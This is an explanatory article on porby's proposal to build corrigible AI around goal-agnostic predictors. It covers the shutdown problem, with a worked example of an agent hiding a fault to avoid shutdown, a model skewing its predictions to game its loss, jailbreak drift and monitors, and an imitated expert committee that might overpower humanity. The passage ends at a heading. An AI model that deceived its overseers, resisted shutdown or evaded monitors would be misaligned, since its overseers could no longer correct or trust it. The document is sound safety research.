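# "Using predictors in corrigible systems": porby's proposal to build correctable AI from models without goals

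## The shutdown problem and the proposal to start from a predictor

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* is an essay on AI safety that an author writing as porby published on 19 July 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where researchers and amateurs discuss the risks of advanced AI. An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist when the people responsible for it try to correct it, change it or shut it down. Porby proposes to build such a system around a predictor, a model trained only to estimate what comes next in a sequence, as a language model does with text. He argues that a predictor can write out the plans of a person with goals without having those goals. If that is right, a predictor could do the difficult work inside a larger piece of ordinary software, and no part of the system would have a reason to keep itself running.

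Porby wrote the essay for the AI Alignment Awards, a contest that the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy supported with $75,000. The contest asked entrants how to design or train AI systems that avoid the shutdown problem. It drew 118 submissions on this problem and one other. Seven won the main prizes, and five more, including porby's, received honorable mentions of $1,000.

### Why a goal gives an agent reason to stay on

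The standard statement of the problem comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which predates today's language models. *Corrigibility* considers an agent that maximizes expected utility, meaning that it has a function U that assigns a number to every outcome, and it picks the action that leads to the highest number on average. Once the agent is off, it can do nothing more to raise U. So for almost any U, staying on scores better than shutting down, even if the agent has no fear of death.

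The same reasoning applies to attempts to change the agent's goal. A future in which the agent pursues a different function scores badly under U, and it scores just as badly if the agent understands that its programmers intended that function from the start.

Soares and colleagues made the point exact with a model of three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written down a first attempt at their own goals, a function called U<sub>N</sub>, which may contain mistakes. An obvious design scores the agent by U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button, and pays it a fixed amount c for shutting down if somebody does. Now suppose that at the first step the agent can hide a fault from the programmers. Hiding it costs the agent an amount k and lowers the chance of a press by d. Write p for the chance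 that the programmers would have left the button alone anyway, and v for what normal operation is worth to the agent after it has paid for the trick. Hiding the fault pays whenever

d × (v − c) > p × k

A made-up example shows how easily this happens. Suppose normal operation is worth 100, shutdown is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. Hiding the fault lowers the value of normal operation by 2 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. Honest behavior is then worth 50 on average, and hiding is worth 88.2. Raising c to 200 creates the opposite problem, because the agent then does best by bringing about its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues point out that it might do harm on purpose to provoke the programmers into pressing the button. With c at exactly 100, the agent gains nothing by hiding the fault or causing its own shutdown. That fix works in the toy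 case, and they went on to study the idea behind it, but none of the proposals they examined met all their minimum requirements for a solution.

There are five of these desiderata, all of them conditions on the function U:

1. If someone presses the shutdown button, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
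4. U gives the agent reason to build other agents, whether helpers or successors, only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. In every other respect the agent pursues U<sub>N</sub>, the goals its programmers wrote down.

Researchers still work from this list. Nayebi (2026) paraphrases it as the definition of corrigibility in a workshop paper.

Soares and colleagues thought it hopeless, as a general approach, to patch a faulty U with penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the underlying incentive remains. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers, and is penalized for deception as they defined it, has reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition doesn't cover. In their view, a design that runs such a search has already gone wrong, even if the search never finds anything. They wanted a system in which the incentive does not arise.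 Porby found their version of the problem hard and asked whether it would become more practical if one started from a model that only predicts, rather than from an agent that maximizes something about the world.

### How training produces a predictor

Developers train a language model on a huge body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the predictive loss, from the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction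 that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

The timing of grading is important to porby's argument. Training grades each prediction separately and immediately, against a text that is already fixed. The model's outputs during this training never enter the text, so it cannot improve its grade on a later token by making that token easier to predict.

This penalty also rewards calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose that in some context one word follows 70% of the time and another 30%. A model that reports exactly those figures gets an average penalty of 0.61. A model that puts 99% on the likelier word averages 1.39, because its penalty is large whenever the other word comes up. Reporting the true frequencies gives the lowest average penalty. A calibrated model therefore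 has no room to shift its probabilities, and porby relies heavily on this. If a predictor acted on an aim of its own, its probabilities would have to move away from the true ones somewhere.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model that has already learned to predict writes whole responses. People judge them, usually by saying which of two they prefer, and developers train a second model to imitate those judgments with a numerical reward. They then tune the language model to write responses that score well, rather than to match a fixed text. The reward typically arrives once, for the finished response, and the tuning reinforces any choice of words that raises it. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's probabilities, which limits the tuning somewhat, though porby doubts that the penalty is robust.

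Porby cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 as evidence of a side effect: fine-tuning made the model's calibration worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. He did not take this as proof that GPT-4 had acquired goals. It does show that a tuned chat model is not quite what predictive loss produced, and porby uses the word "predictor" only for models that have not had the kind of tuning that breaks calibration. Chat models can depart from that standard to different degrees. In his *FAQ* on goal agnosticism (October 2023), porby guessed that the ChatGPT and Claude models of the time departed from the ideal only slightly, and that the "helpful assistant" character might now be partly built into them, whereas an untuned model would need a prompt to produce it.

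### The model and the characters it writes

Porby distinguishes a language model from the characters in its text. This answers a objection that users may raise, that the model must have goals because it argues, makes plans and, if the story calls for it, schemes. The reply builds on *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous author janus, which compared a model trained on prediction to the laws of physics. A student who fails an algebra exam obeys those laws throughout, but the failure isn't evidence that the laws are bad at algebra. Janus called the trained model the simulator, and the characters and processes that appear in its text simulacra. A simulacrum can have aims and beliefs, but the same simulator will just as readily produce another with the opposite aims, or write a scene that includes both and then end it.

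Porby distinguishes two levels of instrumental behavior, which means doing something because it helps to reach a later goal. It is trajectory-level if it belongs to a character or plan in the text the model generates, and model-level if the model itself skews its predictions toward some goal.

If a model trained on millions of recorded chess games is given the first twenty moves of a game in which White is a strong player who wants to win, and is asked to continue, it may give a high probability to a move that sacrifices a rook, because such a player would see the checkmate four moves later. The sacrifice is instrumental to winning, and the model must infer something of White's plan to predict it, but the plan is still White's. If the input says that White is a beginner, the same model predicts blunders. If the game is antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces (an example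 the *FAQ* also uses), it predicts that White will give the rook away for nothing.

Model-level behavior would appear as a consistent bias in the model's predictions. Suppose a player like Black would make a losing mistake in some position 10% of the time, but the model assigns it a probability of 25%. That alone could be an ordinary error. But if the model overestimates the probability of Black's mistakes in game after game, however the input describes the players, the games it generates will tilt toward White. That bias would come from something in the model, not from a character in the text.

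The distinction does not make a predictor's output safe. Porby accepts that a predictor with no goals could still write dangerous instructions, and that following them would end as badly as if a scheming agent had written them. Replying to a reader under the *FAQ*, he said that a character built on such a model will almost certainly have preferences about the world, even if the machinery running it has none. He hopes to secure the machinery. In July 2023, his claim that existing predictors show no model-level instrumental behavior was an impression based on how such models had behaved. He had designed tests for it but had not yet run them.

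### Where the essay came from and what followed

Porby had been working toward this position for some months. An earlier post, *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, placed AI systems on a scale according to how much they act in pursuit of later goals. A game-playing agent that must take thousands of steps before it earns any reward is at the high end, and a predictor that is graded immediately is at the low end. *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, online by 1 March 2023, recast the idea in terms of reward, arguing that grading every output gives training far fewer chances to settle on an unintended goal than a single distant reward does. In *One path to coherence*, posted on 29 June, porby asked what would happen if a predictor with slightly inconsistent preferences began to make them consistent, and argued that it would probably become a purer predictor. In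 the comments he mentioned a much longer piece that he had submitted to the AI Alignment Awards but had not yet published.

When that piece appeared three weeks later, porby opened it with a note listing its shortcomings. He wrote that the entry avoids the contest's framing of the problem. Soares and colleagues had asked for a utility function that makes an agent corrigible, and he had instead examined systems with a different kind of utility function. He also thought some of his examples were weak, mainly those on steering, which involves keeping a long stretch of generated text within its intended conditions. He had cut some material as possibly hazardous, and other ideas were undeveloped. The experiments had missed the deadline, and the essay contains no mathematics that bounds what a predictor might do at the limit of capability.

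In a footnote from July, he added that he expected the tests to find nothing and had already titled the write-up "An unsurprising failure to elicit model-level instrumental behavior". He wanted to run them anyway because a positive result in an existing predictor would undermine many plans besides his own, and people should learn of it early.

The *FAQ* followed on 8 October 2023. In it, porby uses "goal agnostic" for systems that have no unconditional preferences about the outside world, and gives his most extensive answers to objections. He acknowledged in the comments that he means corrigibility in an intuitive sense, which does not solve the original formulation. His empirical work then took a different form from the tests in the contest entry. porby's *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (February 2024) introduced a way to measure how much prompting it takes to draw a given behavior out of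 a model, and he described it as a partial successor to his earlier efforts to check for goal agnosticism. The research paper of the same title came out in May 2025 under the name Ross Nordby (Nordby, 2025).

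## Why an ideal predictor would have no reason to resist shutdown

Porby calls the property he wants goal agnosticism, and the *FAQ* sets two conditions for it. First, the system must have no unconditional preferences about the world outside it, meaning preferences it would have whatever its input. It values, in a loose sense, only giving certain outputs for certain inputs. Second, running the system on a random input must have a negligible chance of producing a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction.

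The condition on preferences isn't enough, as a thought experiment shows. Imagine a machine with a switch that makes it act as either InertBot, which does nothing, or DevilBot, which outputs whatever leads to the worst possible outcomes. The machine has no unconditional preferences, because what it pursues depends on the switch, but one of its two settings is catastrophic. The condition on odds excludes it. By "negligible" porby means far less than 0.1%, something more like the chance of guessing a passage of text from its SHA-256 hash, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the passage. He thinks of a language model as a switch too, with the whole prompt as its setting. In his illustration, the switch has 10<sup>500</sup> positions, and only one of them produces DevilBot itself, as opposed to a story about DevilBot.

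The definition doesn't limit how easily someone could find the bad position on purpose. Porby accepts that a system could meet both conditions and still be extremely dangerous to use.

With enough conditions, a utility function that mentions only inputs and outputs can describe any agent, even a would-be conqueror. Finding such a function therefore doesn't show that a system lacks unconditional preferences about the world. Porby agrees, and instead counts a system as failing if a utility function with such preferences also describes it.

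### The five desiderata

For porby, an ideal predictor is one whose outputs are not systematically biased toward any goal, whatever the input. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, he checks it against the list from Soares and colleagues.

Desiderata 2 and 3, which require the system to neither prevent nor cause a press of the shutdown button, are the easy ones for an ideal predictor to satisfy. Its utility function covers only its next output, given its input, so the button isn't part of it. The predictor also couldn't meddle with the button for some other purpose, because that would bias its outputs, and an ideal predictor is defined as having no such bias.

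Desideratum 1 requires a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, and the predictor's function doesn't provide one. Porby instead relies on the ordinary software around the predictor, which can stop running it. That is enough for most uses. If the system has set up dangerous machinery that needs careful handling, a safe shutdown takes more steps, and people may need the predictor's help to work them out. This is one of porby's departures from the original framing, and it is reasonable as long as nothing the predictor writes can interfere with the software that shuts it down.

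The predictor doesn't meet desideratum 4, which requires it to build only agents that obey shutdown commands, because its function has no terms for successors. Porby also uses "successor" more broadly. Each word a model generates becomes part of its next input, so the character implied by the text at one step is in effect the successor of the character at the previous step, and it can drift over a long text. He sees little difference between a plan that involves building a new agent and any other plan. Both need to be secured, which people may not be able to do quickly.

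It also doesn't meet desideratum 5, which is to pursue the programmers' written goals, U<sub>N</sub>. Porby suspects that this failure is an advantage, provided the system still serves the intention behind those goals. The written goals probably contain mistakes, and a strong maximizer is more likely to find one the more freedom it has. Without maximization, safety and usefulness both depend on getting the right behavior from the predictor.

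But desideratum 5 was also a large part of what made the original problem hard. A rock has no reason to press its own shutdown button or to protect it. Porby uses the example of a rock to argue that safety is of little use in a system too weak to do anything. His proposal therefore depends on a predictor being much more useful than a rock while remaining almost as indifferent to shutdown.

### Why training might produce such a model

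Porby's argument starts from how tightly the training signal constrains a model. The *FAQ* compares two ways of training a simulated two-legged figure to move. With a sparse reward, the figure earns 100 points for getting 100 units along a track and nothing otherwise. With dense feedback, every action earns partial credit for things such as resembling recorded human movement, saving energy and making progress. The sparse reward allows any method of covering the distance, so if a bug in the physics software can launch the figure sideways at Mach 7, the launch earns full marks. Dense feedback leaves far less room for such exploits and makes the figure more likely to learn anything at all. Predictive loss is denser still, because it grades every output against a known answer.

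Tight constraints alone don't show that the resulting model lacks goals, so porby uses an example with chess and antichess. Suppose the training data come from one player of each game. Early on, the model may confuse the two players and assign a high probability to throwing away the queen in an ordinary chess game. The recorded player kept the queen, so the loss goes up, and gradient descent weakens the tendency in that setting. The same tendency predicts well in antichess, so training strengthens it there. The model ends up with both players' preferences, each tied to its own game, and no general preference about chess pieces.

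In porby's example, a model trained only to imitate one chess player could fairly be described as wanting to win at chess. If the training data also includes a Go player, the only unconditional preferences that still fit the model are those the two players share. Once the data includes players of every strength, all human writing, computer programs and logs of physical experiments, porby thinks no shared preferences remain. But he says a model trained to predict one particular person in all circumstances would not be goal agnostic, because people aren't.

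Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, so a model trained only on human writing might learn that preference and resist shutdown. Porby allows that training on all humans could leave some overlap in values, but this doesn't worry him much if the overlap consists of moderate goals that literally everyone endorses. Including programs and logs in the training data is important because a model that let a preference for survival affect its predictions would, for example, predict a log of temperature readings badly.

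Even if the data contain no shared goal, training might create one. A model graded on its predictions might develop the goal of predicting well, which porby distinguishes from merely predicting well. A model with that goal might try to make later predictions easier. It could do so only by changing the probabilities it gives now.

Suppose that at some point in a text, the true probabilities are 0.6 for one word and 0.4 for another. After the likelier word, the rest of the passage is hard to predict and adds 2 nats to the model's loss (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). After the other word, the rest adds only 1 nat. The model therefore shifts its prediction to 0.5 for each word to try to make the easier passage appear more often.

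| How training works | Average total loss with honest odds | Average total loss with shaded odds |
|---|---|---|
| The text is fixed, and each word is graded separately | 0.673 + 1.6 = 2.273 | 0.693 + 1.6 = 2.293 |
| The model's own choice enters the text, and one grade covers the whole episode | 0.673 + 1.6 = 2.273 | 0.693 + 1.5 = 2.193 |

With fixed text, the hard passage follows 60% of the time whatever the model outputs. Shading the probabilities toward the easier passage raises the loss on the current word from 0.673 to 0.693 nats without reducing the loss later, so gradient descent pushes the probabilities back. If the model instead samples the word from its own probabilities, shading makes the easier passage come up more often. This lowers the later loss by 0.1 nats and raises the loss on the current word by 0.02, so a reward for the whole episode would reinforce shading.

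This argument covers the model's outputs better than its internal workings. Most language models are transformers, in which the computation at a later word can use intermediate results from an earlier one. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* concedes that training on later words can therefore shape the work done at word 32 to help predict word 64, even if the prediction at word 32 gets slightly worse. Porby's impression was that the resulting errors aren't biased toward any goal, though he said more detailed tests might show otherwise.

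### Would a predictor become more goal-directed as it improved?

One worry is that strong optimization will turn any loosely organized system into a consistent pursuer of goals. The usual reason is that inconsistent preferences lead to losses. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap until it has its original item back and less money.

Porby argues in *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* that an ideal predictor has "no greater coherence" to reach. It may predict that one character gets rich and another goes broke. Those predictions would be inconsistent if the predictor cared about money, but its utility function covers only what it outputs for each input. The predictor satisfies that function completely as soon as it gives the output, so it needs nothing from the outside world and has no conflict to resolve.

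A real model will have flaws, so *One path to coherence* considers an agent with the three-way cycle. The agent's own preferences can't determine how to break the cycle, because if they could, there would be no cycle. One solution is to keep the behavior and make the preferences conditional, so that the agent values acting a certain way in a certain situation and stops caring about A, B and C in themselves. A person who tried this would have to give up many other things they care about. A model trained on prediction already has mostly conditional preferences, and turning one of them into a preference about the world would make it conflict with the rest. Porby expects any process that favors simple changes to make the preferences conditional. He does not claim that training produces an ideal predictor, and he acknowledges that no theorem forces an inconsistent agent to resolve its preferences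 this way.

Competition, however, works against goal-agnostic systems. Agents that hold on to resources tend to outlast those that don't, and a goal-agnostic system doesn't try to. This selection can happen without any change to the model's weights. Developers might try many programs built around the same predictor, keep the ones that achieve the most, and end up with a goal-seeking system that contains a goalless model.

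### How much the idealization assumes

Much of the argument about the shutdown button is true by definition, because a predictor that protected itself would have biased outputs and so wouldn't be ideal. Porby also assumes away some cases in which a prediction influences what it predicts. In those cases, any of several answers might come true if the predictor gave it, and porby assumes that an ideal predictor doesn't choose among them to serve a goal.

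Porby calls this assumption strong because it requires the model to have learned the predictive loss faithfully, from data that cover practically every kind of input. The arguments about training make faithful learning fairly plausible for inputs like those in the data. They are much weaker for inputs far outside the data, where training never corrected the model.

A system built with a perfect predictor is not necessarily as indifferent as the predictor itself. When a reader asked about thermostats in the comments on the *FAQ*, porby replied that a thermostat is goal agnostic "in an uninteresting way", but that a thermostat set to 72 degrees is not. The setting gives the device a target, and a prompt can do the same for a predictor. The resulting simulacrum may have strong preferences about the world. A combination of several goal-agnostic systems isn't guaranteed to be goal agnostic either.

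A commenter on *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* wrote that a model that can imitate a conversation could also imitate a committee of ten smart people who plan at a thousand times human speed. With network access, the commenter suggested, such a committee might be able to defeat the rest of humanity, even though the underlying model only predicts. Porby agreed and said that his ideas were necessary for one path to safety but not sufficient. An ideal predictor has no reason to resist shutdown, but a committee it imitates might have one, and the committee's ability to resist would depend on what the surrounding software allowed.

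### Whether "utility" and "reward" are the right words

Another commenter on that post objected to the terms "utility" and "reward". Decision theory assigns utility to outcomes or states of the world, and reinforcement learning does the same with reward. Training a predictor instead scores the text or plan it produces. The commenter argued that calling this score a utility or a reward blurs two quite different ways of getting a system to behave.

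Porby replied that he sees no difference in kind. An agent that is part of the world can have preferences about its own behavior, since its behavior is part of the world too. He also pointed to reward shaping, the common practice of adding intermediate rewards when a distant goal gives too little guidance. If a designer kept adding them until every possible output had its own score, reinforcement learning would adjust the model in much the same way as predictive loss does. He used the familiar words deliberately, because he wanted to know whether the theory of utility or reward implied something bad about predictors.

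The commenter wasn't fully persuaded, and noted that developers train some similar models by scoring complete sequences instead of single words. Porby agreed that word-by-word prediction isn't unique, and added that some broader forms of predictive training might begin to select for instrumental behavior. His reply defends the vocabulary adequately, but if reward and predictive loss differ only in degree, calling a model a "predictor" doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Its safety depends on how closely the particular training method constrains it.

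### Two proposals that keep the goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took nearly the opposite approach in *0. CAST* (June 2024). CAST, short for Corrigibility as Singular Target, would give an agent corrigibility as its only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist shutdown. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe the aim as a model whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it.

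Harms thanks porby (Ross Nordby) for early feedback and lists him in the bibliography. By porby's definition, though, a CAST agent is not goal agnostic, because it permanently prefers a world in which certain people stay in control of it. Its safety depends on training having instilled that preference accurately. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks, training runs or papers, had followed. Harms has also withdrawn his proposed formula for human power after finding that an agent maximizing it might do best by ruining the world.

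Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from an agent that already has a goal and alters the goal so that the agent accepts changes to it. The method has three parts:

1. With every action, the agent may refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on blocking updates in other ways.
2. The agent receives its reward immediately. The reward equals the long-run value that the original goal would predict for the action if the agent refused updates, whether or not it does refuse.
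3. The agent gets a small bonus for accepting.

In a made-up example, a task is worth 10 points, unplugging the off-switch subtracts 1, and there is a 50% chance that a human will stop the agent if it lets them. Under the original goal, doing the task and refusing to stop is worth 10, unplugging the switch is worth 9, and doing the task while accepting a stop is worth 5. After the transformation, with a bonus of 0.1, doing the task and accepting a stop scores 10.1, refusing scores 10, and unplugging scores at most 9.1. The agent therefore does the same work as before and leaves the switch alone. If unplugging subtracted nothing, however, it would score as well as leaving the switch alone, so designers must make sure that interference lowers the score.

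According to Hudson, this satisfies desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5, and an extension deals with 4 by letting an agent also refuse updates to any agents it creates. The extension assumes that designers can list the actions that create uncorrectable agents, which may be difficult.

Hudson tested the basic method in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent could disable shutdown signals on its way to a target, and was supposed to disable only the illegitimate ones. Agents with the transformed goal usually did so, while agents trained in the other ways almost never did. In the second, an agent picked fruit and could receive an update to pick only ripe fruit. Giving agents a large reward for being updated also worked fairly well there, but those agents often ignored ripe fruit beside them to go and trigger an update. The 2026 conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds tests on language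 models writing code, with the transformed goal supplied in the prompt.

Like porby's predictor, Hudson's agent cares only about the present step. Its long-term planning comes from the predicted value of each action, while porby's comes from the characters a predictor can imitate. Hudson's method also needs a goal to transform, and if that goal is badly written, the agent will pursue it until somebody corrects it, possibly after the agent has done permanent damage. Porby wanted to avoid writing down such a goal and to rely on what a predictor has already learned about what people mean.

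## Getting useful work from a predictor by conditioning and steering

A model trained only to predict doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may write five more, because questions on the web often come in lists. Developers usually deal with this through RLHF, which porby wants to avoid. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* instead proposes putting the predictor inside ordinary software and controlling it through its input.

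The software runs the system and calls the predictor only for tasks the software can't do itself. Suppose a hospital wants a faster scheduling program. The software sends the slow function to the predictor, gets a rewritten version back, runs it in isolation on several thousand past schedules, and discards it if any result differs. The software never searches for the action that best achieves a goal, and its programmers can read every line of it. Porby compares the result to "good old-fashioned AI", the older tradition of hand-written rules, but without that tradition's limitations.

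Checks like these suit work that is hard to do but easy to verify. The software can test a rewritten function, but not a ten-year economic plan. Porby adds that the source must not be strongly adversarial, since the checks would not catch code written to pass the tests and misbehave later.

A reader noticed that the proposal resembled the plans of Conjecture, an AI company that also wanted to limit the role of opaque models. Porby agreed, but suspected he was more optimistic than Conjecture about safely using much stronger and more general models as components.

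### Good and bad tokens

Everything in a predictor's input narrows what it will write next. Porby calls this conditioning, and prompting is its familiar form. He also suggests training the model to recognize special tokens that stand for the qualities RLHF tries to instill. He wrote that a simple version, with one token for good text and one for bad, "works extremely well".

He was almost certainly referring to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). In November 2023, replying to *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a post about that paper, he said that it deserved to be better known. Korbak and colleagues trained small language models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. In one experiment, they used an automatic classifier to score each sentence of the training text for toxicity, then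 put a token before the sentence marking it as good or bad. The model learned to predict the text with these tokens included. To generate text, they gave the model the good token and let it write.

The effect follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that, without any token, the next sentence would be polite 60% of the time and rude 40%. The classifier labels 95% of polite sentences "good", but only 10% of rude ones. Given the "good" token, the chance of a polite sentence is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.04), or about 93%. The training is still ordinary prediction, so porby sees no strong reason for the extra tokens to give the model goals.

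Across 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with standard training to 0.0011. The model was slightly better than the standard one at predicting the last word of a passage, although a similar model trained on code did worse on a programming test. Deleting the bad text instead worked fairly well, but it reduced capability more in two of the three experiments. Timing also mattered in an experiment on leaking personal information, where a model that had the tokens throughout training scored 0.0013 and one that had them only for the second half scored 0.0018.

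These are good results for such a simple method, but the same classifier labeled the training text and graded the output, so the reported improvement doesn't account for any kind of insult the classifier misses. The models were also tiny compared with anything that could do the difficult work porby has in mind.

### Asking for a level of performance

A decision transformer takes a number instead of a good or bad token. Developers train it on recorded sequences of situations and actions, each labeled with the reward still to come, or reward-to-go. The user supplies the reward they want, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it. In chess, the reward-to-go acts as a skill level. Porby notes that the model can play at any level it saw in training, and somewhat above the best.

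A model told to predict a winning game may not choose the moves that give it the best chance of winning. Suppose that players in the records won only 30% of their games with a sharp opening, because they mishandled the later moves, and half of their games with a quiet one. A model told to predict a win will favor the quiet opening, even if it would handle the later moves of the sharp one well. Karwowski and Douglas (2026) study a structural flaw of this general kind in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*. They prove that retraining a model on its own actions with reinforcement learning, the kind of training porby hopes to do without, reduces the flaw and raises the reward.

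### Separating mixed rewards

Porby's main objection to RLHF is that it combines many qualities into one score. Suppose people grade answers for niceness and correctness, each from 0 to 1, and a model is given only the sum. If a user asks for a total of 1.0, an answer with 0.9 for niceness and 0.1 for correctness fits the request, and so does the reverse. If each quality has its own token, the user can specify both values. The model also has to learn the difference between the qualities, because confusing them would raise its predictive loss.

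Asking for the maximum total of 2.0 is unambiguous because only a perfect answer reaches it, but few real answers do, and a total of 1.5 is still ambiguous. The sum also leaves out any quality that nobody graded. Porby suspects that this omission helps explain why tuning hurt GPT-4's calibration, as OpenAI reported in 2023. If the reward doesn't track calibration, training can make calibration worse without lowering the reward. He also suspects that the instability common in reinforcement learning contributed, and that the human ratings may themselves have implied poor calibration. The GPT-4 result is consistent with all three explanations. He concedes that a sum is too simple a picture of human feedback, because people treat some qualities as requirements and won't trade them for others.

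porby illustrates separate tokens with an invented answer from a model with niceness set to 0.9 and correctness to 0.05. The model cheerfully claims that dolphins have opposable thumbs hidden inside their flippers, but never built a technological civilization because they can't swim. A model that could produce such an answer on request would have to keep niceness and correctness apart. If a token turned out to have a side effect, such as an authoritative tone harming calibration, developers could add a token for calibration, but someone would have to notice the side effect first.

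### Compressing prompts and finding labels

A token can also stand for a whole prompt. Porby's example is a prompt of 30,000 tokens that describes in detail how the model should behave. Developers would compress it as follows:

1. Run the model with the full prompt on many inputs and save what it writes.
2. Replace the prompt with one new token, which porby calls a metatoken.
3. Train the model to predict the saved outputs when it sees the metatoken.

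The metatoken points to behavior the model has learned, so it can stand for any amount of behavior without a fixed limit. Developers could nest metatokens or combine them. In November 2023, porby said that to his knowledge nobody had tried this at a notable scale, though he was sure it would work for anyone willing to pay for the computation. Because the training copies outputs, a loophole in the prompt would probably carry over to the metatoken.

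All these tokens require far more labeled text than people can supply. Porby proposes "data fountains", programs that generate examples with labels. Such a program can produce any number of arithmetic problems, simple proofs or simulations and mark each one right or wrong. He expects a model trained on these alongside human writing to form a sharper concept of correctness. AI judges could label the rest, and would get better as models improve. A judge's interpretation of a token may be slightly off, but porby considers this much less serious than a mistake in a reward function, because nothing in the system pushes the mistake to an extreme.

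A label of "correct" on an arithmetic problem means that the answer is correct, but on a disputed medical question it means only that the judge thought so. From labels of the second kind, the predictor learns to write what the judge would approve.

### Keeping a long output on course

Over a long output, small slips can build on one another. Porby describes a vaguely professional question-and-answer service that drifts until it behaves like an obsessive stalker. He regards a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions, as a much faster kind of drift.

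Porby wants models to correct their own mistakes, as a driver with a map can recover from wrong turns. In his example, the software periodically inserts an instruction for the model to review the text since the last such instruction and correct any errors or dangerous content. Developers could turn this instruction into a metatoken, and eventually train a token for self-correcting behavior in general. Porby says this example is not robust by itself.

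Other programs would monitor the model's outputs and internal activity. The *FAQ* suggests several independent watchdogs, any of which could halt the system. Porby thinks these simple safeguards might work because an ideal predictor isn't trying to defeat them. Even when it predicts a covertly dangerous plan, it has no reason to disguise that fact in its internal activity. Training can create a reason, though, if the reward depends on what the monitors detect in that activity.

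As an invented example, suppose a model has a 0.1% chance at each token of slipping out of its intended role, and never returns to it unaided. After 1,000 tokens, the chance that it has slipped is 63%. If a check every 100 tokens repairs nine slips in ten, with a fresh chance each time to catch what earlier checks missed, the chance that the model is out of its role after any given check is only about 1%. But if one slip in ten is a kind the checks can never detect, the chance of an undetected slip is about 10% after 1,000 tokens and 63% after 10,000. A model that reviews its own writing probably can't detect some of its slips, so the outside monitors need to work differently from the model.

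Porby would measure steering with the same graders that labeled the training text. The graders would score how well long outputs still met the original conditions, and researchers could use the scores to compare methods. Porby expected conditioning to do better than the RLHF used in GPT-4.

Korbak and colleagues ran a similar test for jailbreaks. Another language model wrote prompts meant to draw out bad text, and built on the most successful ones over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal information, models trained with good and bad tokens had scores for bad text up to ten times lower than standard models. On personal information, such a model took ten rounds to reach the score that a model given the tokens only late in training reached after one. The tokens slowed the attack but didn't stop it, since scores were still rising when the test ended.

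### Pressure to build agents

One reader of *Using predictors in corrigible systems* expected people to turn predictors into agents anyway, because an agent can work without a human at every step and break a problem into easier parts. The reader still thought agents with a predictor at their core would be easier to align than other agents.

Porby mostly accepts the prediction. In the *FAQ*, he concedes that a strong optimizer aimed at a goal will outperform a system that isn't an optimizer, and that small increases in agency help with many tasks. He replies that an optimizer is useful only to someone who can specify its goal precisely. Anyone else will get something they didn't want and see that the product is bad. By late 2023, he was describing goal agnosticism as a foundation for building agents that do have goals, and he neither expected nor wanted to prevent people from building them.

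A commenter objected by describing a trading company whose AI hides its insider trading well. The company profits while other people are harmed, so from its point of view the product is good. Porby expected smaller, more visible failures to come first and thought legal liability would then push companies to take some care, though he said this was not guaranteed. His answer is weakest for well-hidden harms like this one, because liability requires somebody to discover them.

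The imitated committee of fast-thinking experts raises the same problem in a more extreme form. The commenter who proposed it under *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* added that a user could tell the imitated people that they wanted to destroy humanity, or let them work on improving their own AI. Another reader proposed outside limits, such as surveillance of computing and an internet on which a rogue AI could not copy itself to thousands of servers within minutes. But porby was not very optimistic about finding a version of his approach that would survive some company removing the safeguards three weeks later.

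### Carelessness and misuse

A system could also do irreversible harm that no agent intended. A commenter on the *FAQ* imagined an AI that was vastly better than people at inventing nanotechnology but only slightly better at being careful. It could have spent longer checking the consequences of its actions, but it didn't want anything, so it had no reason to.

Porby agreed that this could happen and classed it as accidental misuse by humans. In his view, people would have failed to condition the system into an agent that avoids massive, irrevocable actions until it is sufficiently sure, probably after consulting humans. This makes safety depend heavily on the conditioning. Training a token for caution requires examples of careful and careless work, which people would struggle to label for technology they don't yet understand.

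Misuse worried porby more than any flaw in the predictor. The *FAQ* rates the core capabilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons. In the comments in 2023, he put the probability of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at about 30%, and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse, which his proposal does little to reduce.

Conditioning may help someone with bad intentions, because a model that has learned to tell good text from bad can write bad text on request. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can withhold the token that requests bad text, but it can't stop anyone who has a copy of the model from using that token. When a reader argued that a fully modifiable open-source system of this kind could never be consistently safe, porby agreed and said that releasing one at the limit of capability would give everyone a button that ends the world.

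### The forecast about industry

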